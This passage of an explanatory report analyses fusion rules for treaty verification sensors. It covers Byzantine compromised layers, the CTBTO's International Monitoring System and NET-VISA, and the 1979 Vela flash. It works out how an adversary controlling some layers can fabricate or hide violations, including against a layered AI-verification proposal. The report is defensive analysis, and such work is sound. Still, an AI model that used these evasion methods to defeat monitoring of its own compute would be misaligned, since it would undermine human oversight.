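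Uncertainty about p_D matters much less, because p_D can't exceed 1. The ratio would rise by only a quarter if the layer turned out to catch every violation, but twentyfold if p_F turned out to be 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent. Parties that can run only a few tests of a new layer will probably want to stage violations, since a detection is more impressive than a year without alarms, but quiet years are more useful for establishing how much weight an alarm should carry.

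Untested layers of the same design also share their uncertainty. If two layers use the same new sensor, the first alarm is partly evidence that the sensor is prone to false alarms. With the flat starting distributions and the clean record above, two alarms have a likelihood ratio of about 920, compared with 1,730 if the two error rates are treated as unrelated.

### Findings that hold across a range

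Sometimes there is no good basis for even a starting distribution. Shafer illustrates this with an old puzzle in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, each with equal probability. A guard who knows which one, but may not reveal Art's own fate, tells Art that Carl will go free. Art's chance of execution now depends on how the guard would choose between naming Bob and naming Carl if Art were the one to die. It is one third if the guard would name Carl half the time, one half if always, and zero if never. Shafer concludes that Art cannot make a good Bayesian argument if he has no idea how the guard chooses.

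Art can still say that his chance is at most one half. A treaty body that receives a whistleblower's tip is in a similar position, since it may not know how informants choose what to report. It can calculate the result for every reasonable combination of prior and error rates, and report a finding only if the finding holds for all of them.

Suppose the body allows a prior between 0.1 and 5 per cent, a p_D between 0.4 and 0.95, and a p_F between 0.1 and 6 per cent. The upper limit on p_F is about what 50 clean site-years can support at 95 per cent confidence. The lower limit on p_D is close to what three detections in three tests can support. For two alarms and one silence from independent layers, the methods then compare as follows:

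| Method | Probability of, or support for, a violation |
|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, no prior | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Dempster's rule, prior of 1% | 5% |
| Bayesian, prior of 1%, Beta(1, 1) for p_F | 78% |
| Bayesian, prior of 1%, Beta(0.1, 0.9) for p_F | 99.7% |
| Range of priors and error rates | 0.2% to more than 99.9% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the masses of 0.7 and 0.5 came from judgement and the Bayesian figures came from test records. The comparison does show how much a single number can leave out. Each of the first four rows looks like an answer, but the last row shows that the body's tests cannot yet settle the question.

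The range method protects innocent states but can make a system miss nearly all violations. Suppose six independent layers have these ranges, and the body reports a violation only if its probability is above 50 per cent throughout the ranges. All six layers then have to alarm (the AND rule), which catches only 4.7 per cent of violations if the true p_D is 0.6. If each layer completes 500 clean site-years instead of 50, the upper limit on p_F falls to about 0.6 per cent. Four alarms are then enough, and detection rises to 54 per cent.

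The absence of alarms can be informative even with the wide ranges. If none of the six layers raises an alarm, the upper end of the range for the probability of a violation falls from 5 to 0.4 per cent. The body could therefore reassure the parties about most sites without alarms. Many alarms would remain undecided, and the body could send inspectors to the sites where they occurred.

Before the first alarm, the parties would need to agree on the width of the ranges and on a schedule for narrowing them as test results come in. After an alarm, a suspected state would argue for wide ranges and its accusers for narrow ones.

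## How many compromised layers can a fusion rule survive?

Test records show how a layer behaves when nobody interferes with it, so they are a poor guide to a *Byzantine sensor*, a layer whose reports an adversary controls. The name comes from a puzzle that Lamport and colleagues published in 1982. As Vempaty, Tong and Varshney (2013) recount it in *Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data*, the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a battle plan by messenger, although some may be traitors. *Communication with Adversarial Users* (2026) describes the same problem in machine learning spread over many computers, where participants may send false updates.

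Whoever controls a layer may want to hide a violation or fabricate one. A violating state has reason to keep the layers it controls from raising alarms, while a rival may want an innocent state accused. A state that plans to cheat later may even gain from false alarms about itself now, if those alarms lead other governments to ignore the system.

### When the reports carry no information

Suppose an adversary controls a share α of the layers, and the central body doesn't know which ones. If α is large enough, the adversary can make the reports follow the same distribution under compliance and under violation. The central body is then *blind*, meaning it can do no better than rely on its prior.

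The share needed depends on what the adversary knows. Suppose first that each compromised layer knows only its own observation and always reports the opposite. The probability that a randomly chosen layer reports an alarm is then

under compliance: (1 − α) × p_F + α × (1 − p_F)

under violation: (1 − α) × p_D + α × (1 − p_D)

The difference between the two is (1 − 2α)(p_D − p_F), which is zero when α is one half. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) proves that no other way of altering these reports can make the difference zero with a smaller share of compromised layers.

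Now suppose the adversary knows whether the state is complying. Its layers can always alarm under compliance and always stay silent under violation:

under compliance: (1 − α) × p_F + α

under violation: (1 − α) × p_D

These are equal when

α = (p_D − p_F) / (1 + p_D − p_F)

In the six-layer example this is 0.58/1.58, or about 37 per cent. A randomly chosen layer then alarms 38 per cent of the time whatever the state does.

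Kailkhura and colleagues call it obviously unrealistic to assume that attackers know the truth. That is fair for their main application, in which radios sense whether a frequency is in use. But a state that violates a treaty knows it, so planning for the lower threshold is safer.

Reaching 37 per cent requires both kinds of deception, though. An adversary that knows the truth but practises only one needs far more layers:

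| What the compromised layers do | Share needed to blind the centre |
|---|---|
| Report the opposite of what they observe | 50% |
| Alarm under compliance, stay silent under violation | 37% |
| Alarm under compliance, report honestly under violation | 59% |
| Report honestly under compliance, stay silent under violation | 97% |

If a state only suppresses alarms to hide its violations, alarms from the uncompromised layers stay rare in years when it complies, so even one is good evidence of a violation. But the state can defeat a particular rule without silencing every layer. A 2-of-6 rule never detects anything once five layers are silenced, because it needs two alarms and only one layer can still raise one.

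All four figures assume identical, conditionally independent layers that each send one bit only once. They also assume that every layer is equally likely to be compromised and that the central body is not compromised.

### What the attacker knows

Marano, Matta and Tong studied the informed attacker in 2009. They fixed the false alarm probability, let honest sensors send readings of any size, and found the blinding share and the most damaging false reports when the compromised share is smaller than that. When sensors send full readings, the formula above uses the largest gap between p_D and p_F that any threshold can produce. In the running example this gap is 0.75, at a threshold of about 1.16, so the blinding share rises from 37 to 43 per cent.

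Pramod Varshney's group at Syracuse University later studied attackers with less knowledge. Kailkhura and colleagues consider one that doesn't know k and wants each report to be wrong as often as possible. If one site-year in 100 contains a violation, their formulas imply that such an attacker should turn silence into alarms and leave genuine alarms alone, because nearly every site-year is compliant. Reversing every report does more harm only if violations occur in more than one site-year in 31. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) also finds that reversing every report is not always the worst attack. A central body that prepares only for reversed reports may therefore be unprepared for the most harmful attack.

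Ignorance can also make an attacker much weaker. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) considers layers that each send the fusion centre one of several grades. The attacker can change the grades that compromised layers send, but knows neither the truth nor the cut points between grades. Under these conditions, using more grades greatly improves security. To see why, take four grades and let each compromised layer replace its true grade with one of the other three at random. A grade that an honest layer sends with probability q then appears with probability

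(1 − α) × q + α × (1 − q)/3

which stops depending on q only when α reaches 75 per cent. But an attacker who knows how often each grade occurs under compliance and under violation can swap incriminating grades for reassuring ones, and the share falls back to one half. Treaty parties would negotiate the grades together, so they should expect an attacker to know them.

### Counting compromised layers

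With six layers, it is easier to plan for a fixed number of compromised layers than for a percentage. Let f be the largest number of layers an adversary might control, and suppose for now that honest layers never err.

If the state is complying, the adversary can produce at most f alarms. A k-of-n rule therefore resists fabrication if k is greater than f. If the state is violating, the adversary can silence f layers and the other n − f will alarm, so the rule detects the violation if k is no greater than n − f. Both conditions hold for some k only if

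f + 1 ≤ n − f, or n ≥ 2f + 1

With six layers and f = 1, any k from 2 to 5 works. With f = 2, only 3 and 4 work. With f = 3, no k works, and a seventh layer is necessary.

A single compromised layer can defeat both OR and AND, because it can trigger a system alarm under OR and block one under AND, whatever the other five layers report. Each rule fails in only one direction, however. OR still detects the violation if an adversary silences a layer, so it remains a good rule against a state that can only suppress alarms.

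No fusion rule can beat the 2f + 1 limit. Suppose that three of six layers alarm and three are silent, and that an adversary may control any three. The state may be complying while the adversary controls the three that alarm, or violating while the adversary controls the three that are silent. The reports are identical in both cases, so every rule gets one of them wrong. *Resilient Detection in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* (2014) reaches the corresponding result for noisy measurements. If an attacker can manipulate at least half of them, the detector with the lowest worst-case error ignores them all.

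### When honest layers also err

Real layers miss violations and raise false alarms, which makes the adversary's work easier. To fabricate a finding, it needs only k − f false alarms from the n − f honest layers. To hide a violation, it needs fewer than k of them to alarm. The next table gives the worst P_F and the worst P_D for the running example:

| Rule | P_F, f = 1 | P_D, f = 1 | P_F, f = 2 | P_D, f = 2 |
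|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 97.4% |
| 2-of-6 | 9.6% | 91.3% | 100% | 82.1% |
| 3-of-6 | 0.38% | 68.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% |
| 4-of-6 | 0.008% | 33.7% | 0.23% | 13.0% |
| 5-of-6 | below 0.001% | 7.8% | 0.003% | 0% |
| AND | below 0.001% | 0% | below 0.001% | 0% |

The counting argument permits a 2-of-6 rule when one layer is compromised (f = 1). But an adversary who controls one layer at a complying site then needs only one false alarm from the other five to trigger a false system alarm, and has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years. The 3-of-6 rule largely prevents this, but it detects only 82 per cent of violations when nobody interferes and 68 per cent when one layer is silenced. For f = 2, both permitted rules miss more than half of all violations in the worst case.

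Adding layers helps, but with the same thresholds, a counting rule needs at least 12 layers to do as well with one compromised layer as 2-of-6 does with none. The 12-layer rule that achieves this is 4-of-12, with a worst-case P_F of 0.12 per cent and a worst-case P_D of 97.1 per cent.

The loss is smaller if the central body can watch the same layers for many years. Ren, Yan and Mo (2017), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*, study this case for a fixed set of compromised sensors that may collude. They measure how fast the probability of a wrong finding shrinks as reports accumulate, and show that f compromised sensors can cancel the evidence of 2f sensors. Suppose one layer may be compromised, and layer A's record suggests a violation while layer B's suggests compliance. Either A is compromised and the state is complying, or B is compromised and the state is violating.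 The two records cancel out, so the central body has to decide using the other layers.

Their numerical example uses a p_F of 0.02 and a p_D of 0.6. At those rates, in the long run, each further year of reports from six honest layers divides the probability of a wrong finding by about 6.8. The factor is at best 3.6 with one compromised layer and 1.9 with two, and with three, more years don't help. So over a long period the limit is half the layers, even against an informed attacker. The 37 per cent threshold is lower because it applies to a single round of reports. As years of evidence accumulate, each honest layer's record becomes nearly conclusive, p_D − p_F approaches 1, and the threshold rises towards one half. But a treaty body can't wait for decades of evidence about a violation that is already under way.

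The weighted sum that is best when all layers are honest can fail completely when some are compromised. In Ren and colleagues' example, the adversary controls two of nine sensors. If both always alarm at a complying site, they add 6.8 to the sum each year, while the seven honest sensors subtract 5.7 on average. The sum therefore rises by an average of 1.1 a year and eventually passes any threshold.

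Ren and colleagues propose a different test, which first checks whether any seven of the nine records together look enough like compliance, then whether any seven look enough like violation. It uses the ordinary sum only if neither is true. In some cases, such as bell-shaped readings with equal scatter, this protection doesn't worsen long-run performance when nobody attacks. In the 0.02 and 0.6 example it does, but giving up about a tenth of the maximum protection makes the test perform almost as well as the ordinary sum when there is no attack.

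They also consider sensors that are certain to be honest. In a six-layer system, securing one or two layers doesn't raise the long-run limit if an adversary can still compromise two of the others, because the honest majority already provides that much protection. Securing three layers raises the limit by half.

### Finding the compromised layer

A central body could also try to identify compromised layers and discard their reports. A common method gives each layer a *reputation score*. As *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes it, the central body makes an interim decision in each period, counts how often each sensor disagrees with it, removes those that disagree too often, and applies a k-of-n rule to the rest. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* credits Rawat and colleagues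 with one such scheme. The method works only while compromised sensors are a minority, because the interim decision must usually be right. Otherwise the central body may remove the honest sensors.

Reputation scores suit a radio network that makes thousands of decisions about a signal that comes and goes. In a treaty with few violations, they would catch a compromised layer that always alarms, but not one that never does. Over ten years of compliance, the output of a layer that always alarms differs from the interim decision about ten times, and that of an honest layer about 0.2 times. The output of a compromised layer that never alarms doesn't differ at all, so the layer scores better than the honest ones until the violation it is meant to hide. Staged violations could expose such a layer, but only if the adversary can't distinguish them from real ones.

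Other defences face a similar shortage of data. Vempaty, Varshney and Ray (2012) propose an algorithm that lets the fusion centre learn over time how compromised sensors behave and adjust the false discovery rate used to set the sensors' thresholds. *Deep Learning for Resilient Adversarial Decision Fusion in Byzantine Networks* (2024) trains a neural network on past reports together with the true state of the system in each period. A treaty body would seldom know the true state, least of all when a layer had hidden a violation.

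### One supplier behind several layers

The 2f + 1 limit assumes that taking over one layer gives an adversary no control of another. If one firm supplies the software for three layers, a single compromise of that software gives f = 3, and no rule for six layers survives it. An accidental fault in the software would occur at a random time, but an adversary can choose when to act and which reports to falsify. The adversary can also act at every site that uses the software.

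The parties should therefore list the sets of layers that a single adversary could control. When layers make no errors of their own, a rule can resist both fabrication and concealment only if no two of those sets together include every layer. The 2f + 1 limit is the special case in which the adversary can control any f layers.

Take the three groups in the AI proposal by Baker and colleagues, with one on-chip layer, two off-chip and three based on personnel. Suppose an adversary could control any one whole group. If it controls the personnel group, every counting rule fails: with k at 3 or less it can fabricate a finding, and with k at 4 or more it can block one. A rule that requires alarms from two different groups survives. If the honest layers are independent, it performs as follows:

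| Compromised group | Worst P_F | Worst P_D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42% | 90.8% |
| On-chip (1 layer) | 9.6% | 78.6% |
| Off-chip (2 layers) | 7.8% | 56.2% |
| Personnel (3 layers) | 5.9% | 50.4% |

These worst cases are not good, but in each the central body's finding still depends on what the state is doing. When nobody interferes, detection is about five percentage points lower than with 2-of-6.

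Shared communications can do as much damage as a shared supplier. Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?*, analyse networks in which some sources reach the decision-maker only through others. Every message carries a digital signature, which proves who sent it but not that it is true. Mallick and Chebolu confirm that when conditionally independent sources all report directly, f compromised sources can cancel the evidence of any 2f sources. The loss can be much larger when messages are relayed.

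In their example, six stations hold a total of 27 units of evidence, and one station may be compromised. If every station could report directly, at least 11 units would survive. In another network, three stations can reach the decision-maker only through a fourth, which acts as a relay. There, 9 units survive if one of the three most informative stations has a direct link, and 2 survive if all three are behind the relay. The decision-maker always keeps its own evidence, which is a reason for a treaty body to have its own inspectors.

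To group layers correctly, the parties must trace suppliers as well as technologies. If one firm made the on-chip features, the network taps and the analog sensors, the proposal's six layers would form two groups of three. No fusion rule could then withstand an adversary who could take over either group.

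## How does the nuclear test ban's monitoring network combine its sensors?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 and is not yet in force, but its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs most of the planned sensor network, the *International Monitoring System*. A central body combines the sensors' reports every day.

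The system has four kinds of station. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters to catch radioactive particles, and 40 of them will also sample xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground explosion. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts the certified stations at the end of 2025, and CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives the share of data that they delivered in 2024:

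| Type of station | Planned | Certified | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 96% (particles), 87% (xenon) |
| Total | 321 | 293 | |

Fourteen of the 16 planned laboratories are also certified. An infrasound station in Antarctica was certified on 5 October 2026, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. This brings the number of stations to at least 294.

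A certified station may still be out of order. All 11 hydroacoustic stations had certificates in 2025, but one at Diego Garcia had a damaged cable. The network reached full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time after the cable's repair in 2026, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

A host country could also try to interfere with its station. To protect against this, each station signs its data with a secret key held in tamper-resistant hardware, and seismic stations report whether the equipment vault door is open (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012, *CTBTO*). The signature shows that nobody changed the data on the way to Vienna, but it cannot stop a host from cutting the power.

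### From a tremor to a bulletin

When the ground shakes hard enough to register at several seismic stations, software compares each station's average signal over a short window with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio jumps. It then measures the arrival time, the direction the wave came from (its *azimuth*) and how quickly the wave crossed the station (its *slowness*), which helps estimate the source's distance. An *array*, a group of seismometers spread over several kilometres, measures direction and slowness much better than a single instrument.

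The International Data Centre in Vienna works out which detections come from the same event. This step, called *association*, produces three automatic event lists, at one, four and six hours after the data arrive. The first list uses only the fastest sources. The Centre then requests recordings from auxiliary seismic stations near the listed events and adds infrasound data, which arrive later because infrasound travels slowly.

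Human analysts review the third list. They correct arrival times, separate events that the software merged, delete false ones and search for any it missed. Every event they confirm goes into the *Late Event Bulletin*. Those that also meet the formal *event definition criteria* go into the *Reviewed Event Bulletin*, the Centre's official list, published about two days after the event. In 2024 the Late Event Bulletin had 47,553 events and the Reviewed Event Bulletin had 34,849, or about 95 a day. Nearly all were earthquakes or other events unrelated to nuclear tests.

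### The criteria as a weighted count

Each measurement that helps to locate an event adds to its weight. Coyne and colleagues list these weights for the first wave to arrive at a primary station:

| Station | Arrival time | Azimuth | Slowness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic array | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Single three-component seismometer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Hydroacoustic | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
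| Infrasound | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |

Later seismic waves from the same event add less weight. To enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin, an event needs a total weight of at least 4.6 and measurements from at least three primary stations, which here include hydroacoustic and infrasound stations. The automatic lists require a weight of only 3.55. Auxiliary seismic stations add no weight, but the Centre uses them to locate the event more accurately.

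This rule combines a weighted k-of-n rule with a plain 3-of-n rule. Three arrays pass with a total weight of 5.4, and one array with two single seismometers just passes with 4.6. Three single seismometers fail with 4.2. Two arrays that each record two waves reach 6.6 but still fail, because the plain rule requires three stations.

A k-of-n rule only counts yes-or-no alarms, but the network also requires the stations' reports to agree. A surface event has three unknowns: latitude, longitude and time. Three arrival times can usually fit some point on the Earth even if the signals are unrelated, so they provide almost no check. Three arrays supply nine measurements, which leaves six that could contradict the location. If unrelated signals passed each of these checks one time in ten, and the checks were independent, three arrays would agree by chance about once in a million.

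Unlike Chair and Varshney's weighted sum, the criteria also don't count missed detections against an event. An event that three distant stations detected gets the same weight whether or not a sensitive station near the event also detected it. Kvaerna (2011) tested ways to fix this for the automatic lists, using each station's known detection capability to judge whether an event was plausible.

The weights in the event definition criteria do not come from measured error rates. Pearce (2013), in *Role of 'Event Definition Criteria'*, writes that the criteria were mainly meant, in the mid-1990s, to limit analysts' workload. He objects that they do not measure an event's size or quality, or the uncertainty of its location.

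### Confirmed events that fail the criteria

The share of confirmed events that fail the criteria has grown as the network has expanded. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, put it at 4 per cent in 2002 and 26 per cent in 2022. Their later poster, *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products* (2025), gives 4.5 per cent for 2002 and about 26.5 per cent for the last five years. The poster's event counts are consistent with this growth, with about 1,000 confirmed events failing in 2002 and about 12,700 in 2024.

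Many of these failures come from events that only two primary stations recorded. Infrasound and underwater sound often reach just two stations because of conditions in the air or the sea, even when the signals are clear. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos found that 70 per cent of excluded events from 2015 to 2024 with a weight of at least 3.5 had a weight of 3.6 or 3.7. Two stations with a full set of measurements give a combined weight of 3.6.

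One proposal is to accept events with two primary stations and a weight above 3.5, if the area where the event probably occurred is smaller than 10,000 square kilometres. This would add about 10 to 17 per cent to the official bulletin. Since analysts have already confirmed these events, publishing them should add few false ones. But 10,000 square kilometres is ten times the largest area that the treaty allows an on-site inspection to cover, so some of the added events would be too poorly located for an inspection. The case for the change is still fairly good, because a state testing a small device in secret would want few stations to record it.

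### Two ways to associate detections

The Centre has used a program called *Global Association* since 2001. The program divides the Earth into cells. For each cell, it looks for combinations of detections that an event there could have caused, and then it resolves overlaps between these combinations. This last step depends on many settings that engineers have to tune by hand.

*NET-VISA*, which grew out of a project that began in 2009, uses Bayes' rule instead. Its model has four main parts:

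- how often events occur at each place, based on ten years of earthquake records plus a small allowance for an event anywhere
- when a wave should reach each station, and how far the measured time, azimuth and slowness usually differ from the prediction
- how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size at a given distance
- how often each station records noise, or the trailing echoes of an earlier wave

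The program proposes events, moves them, reassigns detections between them and discards events with low scores. An event's score compares the probability that it happened with the probability that all its detections were noise or echoes. The score is close to the likelihood ratio in the earlier sections, but includes a prior. A missed detection at a sensitive station now lowers the score.

NET-VISA learns many of its probabilities from bulletins that analysts have reviewed. For several years it relearned them every week from the latest 60 days of bulletins. The Centre's staff chose that period after testing several alternatives, giving a false event one tenth the weight of a missed one. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that learns from five to ten years of data and keeps the learned probabilities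 for a year or longer, which should make its output more consistent.

### How much NET-VISA improves detection

An early research version missed about 60 per cent fewer events than Global Association. The Centre later ran both programs on the same detections from July 2018 to July 2019 and compared their lists with the Reviewed Event Bulletin:

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Official events that the program found | 69.8% | 86.4% |
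| Program's events that were not in the official bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

The share of missed events fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The second row overstates the false alarms because it includes some real events that failed the criteria.

This comparison depends on the analysts' findings, and the analysts started from Global Association's list. A test on 2013 data avoided this dependence by using events that independent seismologists had located to within five kilometres. NET-VISA found 93 of these events that both Global Association and the analysts had missed, while the analysts found eight that both programs had missed. NET-VISA also listed 15 per cent more events than Global Association that year, so part of its advantage may come from a looser threshold.

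Analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018 to look for events missing from the main list. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared two 1,200-day periods before this change with one after it. Confirmed events rose by 4.6 per cent, or about seven a day. Changes in the network or in the number of earthquakes may also have contributed to the rise. However, the automatic list became slightly shorter in the last period, so an increase in earthquakes is a less likely cause.

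The 55 per cent and 4.6 per cent figures are consistent because analysts already found by hand most of the events that Global Association missed. Much of NET-VISA's benefit may therefore be the time it saves analysts. In one trial, they examined 177 extra events that NET-VISA proposed from five days of data. They confirmed 75, of which 33 met the official criteria.

CTBTO reports that in 2025 the member states' technical working group accepted NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for analysts. The old criteria may understate the gain, since applying them to NET-VISA's output lowers its performance by 5 per cent, according to the 2023 study by Nikolova and Spiliopoulos. Pearce had warned against using the criteria to judge new programs.

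### Separating explosions from earthquakes

The next step, *event screening*, removes events that look natural. According to Coyne and colleagues, the Centre's most effective test compares two measures of an event's size, mb from waves that travel through the Earth's interior and Ms from waves that travel along its surface. For the same mb, an explosion has a smaller Ms than an earthquake. Other tests use depth, because many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill to place a bomb, and location, because an explosion in the sea would produce clear hydroacoustic signals.

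An event may pass through the screen because it was too small for a reliable Ms, so passing does not necessarily make it suspicious. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes how to allow for this by screening out an event only when the evidence reaches a chosen level of confidence. Its test data were more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997, including two Chinese nuclear tests.

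Even a very good screen leaves far more earthquakes than nuclear tests, because tests are so rare. The Reviewed Event Bulletin listed about 363,000 events from 2015 to 2024, and North Korea declared three tests in that time. A screen that removed 99 per cent of the other events would still leave about 3,600 of them alongside the three tests, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the remaining events would be a nuclear test.

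### Connecting xenon to a tremor

Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear. Radioactive particles or xenon can show that, but they may arrive days or weeks later at a station thousands of kilometres away. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so the CTBTO ran three mobile xenon detectors in Japan in 2025 to measure normal levels.

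*Atmospheric transport modelling* connects the two kinds of evidence. It uses weather records to trace the air backwards from the station. The resulting map shows where and when a release could have happened and still reached the filter, and how large it would have had to be. Analysts then check whether a suspicious waveform event matches one of those places and times.

A match is weak evidence without screening. At 95 official events a day, a map covering 2 per cent of the Earth's surface over two weeks would contain about 27 events by chance if they were spread evenly over the globe. The proportions of different xenon isotopes narrow the search further. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity in about five days and xenon-131m in about twelve, so their ratio indicates how long ago the nuclear reaction took place.

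### North Korea's test of February 2013

On 12 February 2013 North Korea exploded a nuclear device inside a mountain. The technologies recorded very different things:

| Technology | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| Seismic | Clear signals at 94 stations, magnitude about 4.9 |
| Infrasound | Signals at two stations |
| Hydroacoustic | No station in the CTBTO's published count |
| Radionuclide | Nothing attributable for 55 days, then two xenon isotopes at Takasaki in Japan |

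The seismic evidence far exceeded the criteria, since arrival times at any five primary stations would have been enough. The infrasound signals added little. Hydroacoustic stations are poor at detecting explosions under mountains, so the lack of hydroacoustic signals was not evidence against a test.

The xenon reached Takasaki in April. Its isotope ratio was consistent with a nuclear reaction more than 50 days earlier, and wind models showed that the test site was a possible source. The gas had probably stayed underground until shortly before the detection. The CTBTO could not completely rule out a release from a reactor or another nuclear facility, but it knew of no such release. The xenon would have been much harder to interpret without the seismic event, which supplied a place and a date.

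A rule that required both seismic and radionuclide evidence would have delayed the alarm for North Korea's 2013 test by eight weeks and missed its 2009 test, from which no station detected xenon. A rule that required only xenon would have caused false alarms, because ordinary nuclear facilities also release it. The Centre's procedure avoids both problems by accepting seismic evidence without xenon and using xenon, when there is any, to determine whether the explosion was nuclear.

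NET-VISA's prior favours places with many earthquakes, which is a worry because a secret test could take place somewhere that has none. In a later run on the 2013 data, the program gave that year's test a score of 821.5, after a penalty of only 12.7 for its unusual location. The smallest such penalty for any event that year was 4.4. If the scores are natural logarithms, the program therefore treated an event at the test site as about 4,000 times less likely beforehand than one in the most active area. The penalty made no difference to the 2013 test, because so many stations recorded it, but it might matter for an event that only three or four recorded.

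CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* states that the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. That record is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a detection probability as low as 61 per cent, and all six tests took place at the same site. The strength of the signals is better evidence of the network's ability to detect tests. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026) that the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

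### Why the Centre does not accuse anyone

The Reviewed Event Bulletin gives the time, place and size of each event, but no finding that a state has broken the treaty. CTBTO describes the Centre's role as supporting states in their own verification by giving them data and analysis. The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement about the nature of any event to the states.

This division of work makes the fusion problem easier, because the Centre has to decide only whether signals came from the same event and whether that event looks natural. It does not need to estimate the prior probability that a named member is cheating or how much harm a false accusation would do. States can add satellite images or secret intelligence that they would not give to an international body. They also receive the stations' data with the bulletin, so they can examine signals recorded by only one station, which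 can never meet the official criteria.

The drawback is that states can reach opposite conclusions. President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). An on-site inspection could help settle such a dispute, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force had not, including the United States and China.

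States also differ in their ability to use the data. A government without seismologists has to trust the Centre's summary or another country's experts. Since 2022, a CTBTO programme has provided equipment and training to reduce this gap, and 17 states have set up or revived national data centres under it.

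## What happened when a single satellite reported a nuclear test in 1979?

In 1979, before the present monitoring network existed, one satellite detected a possible nuclear test. Shortly before 1 a.m. Universal Time on 22 September, two light sensors on the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of the kind that a nuclear explosion in the air produces. It seemed to come from the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The United States had launched the Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to watch for breaches of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. No state admitted to a test, and American experts reached opposite conclusions about the evidence.

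### How a bhangmeter recognises a nuclear explosion

The two sensors, called *bhangmeters*, record brightness over time. As Wright and De Geer explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), a nuclear fireball brightens as it grows, then dims as the shock wave at its surface cools. The shock wave at first hides the hotter gas inside, but it becomes transparent as it cools further, and the escaping light raises the brightness to a second peak. The second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99 per cent of the energy. Natural events might match the brightness or the timing, but Wright and De Geer know of none that matches both.

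The timing also indicates the size of the explosion. In 1979 the dip came after 5 milliseconds and the second peak after 53, which fits an explosion of 1 to 2 kilotons, roughly a tenth the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

A bhangmeter starts recording when light is bright enough and rises fast enough. Lightning and cosmic rays had triggered recordings hundreds of thousands of times, and analysts rejected them by the shape of the signal. About a hundred signals had no known cause, and analysts called them the "Vela zoo". The satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, all confirmed by other evidence as nuclear tests. Even with that record, up to 7 per cent of double flashes could still be false alarms, at 95 per cent confidence. The 41 tests were by states such as France and China, which tested openly, so the prior probability of a test was much higher than for a flash over a remote ocean.

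Vela 6911 was ten years old and past its design life. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault had cut off the second half of every recording. The satellite had therefore made no complete recording of a confirmed explosion with both sensors since June 1972. Laser tests showed that the sensors still worked normally, but the laser pulses lasted about a millisecond, too short to reproduce the long second pulse of an explosion.

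### The search for other evidence

| Source | When collected | What it showed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other satellites | 22 September | No flash | Weak evidence against a test, because of cloud and partial coverage |
| Aircraft and ground air samplers | September to November | No bomb debris | Some evidence against a test |
| Underwater microphones | 22 September | A sound whose timing fitted the flash | Strong or negligible, depending on the background noise |
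| Arecibo radio telescope | 22 September | A wave in the upper atmosphere | Weak, with a 1 in 50 chance of coincidence |
| Sheep thyroids | October and November | Traces of iodine-131 | 3.1 standard deviations above background |

The underwater sound is potentially the strongest of these. Sound can cross an ocean in the layer where it travels slowest, because the water above and below bends it back. De Geer and Wright (2018) reconstruct the US Naval Research Laboratory's findings in the second part of *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. Three microphones near Ascension Island recorded a sharp pulse at 02:43. The laboratory estimated from how much the pulse had spread out that it had travelled about 10,000 kilometres. At 1.5 kilometres per second, it would have started at about 00:52, within a minute or so of the flash. The suspected site, near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands, is only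 6,600 kilometres from Ascension in a straight line, so the sound probably bounced off an undersea ridge.

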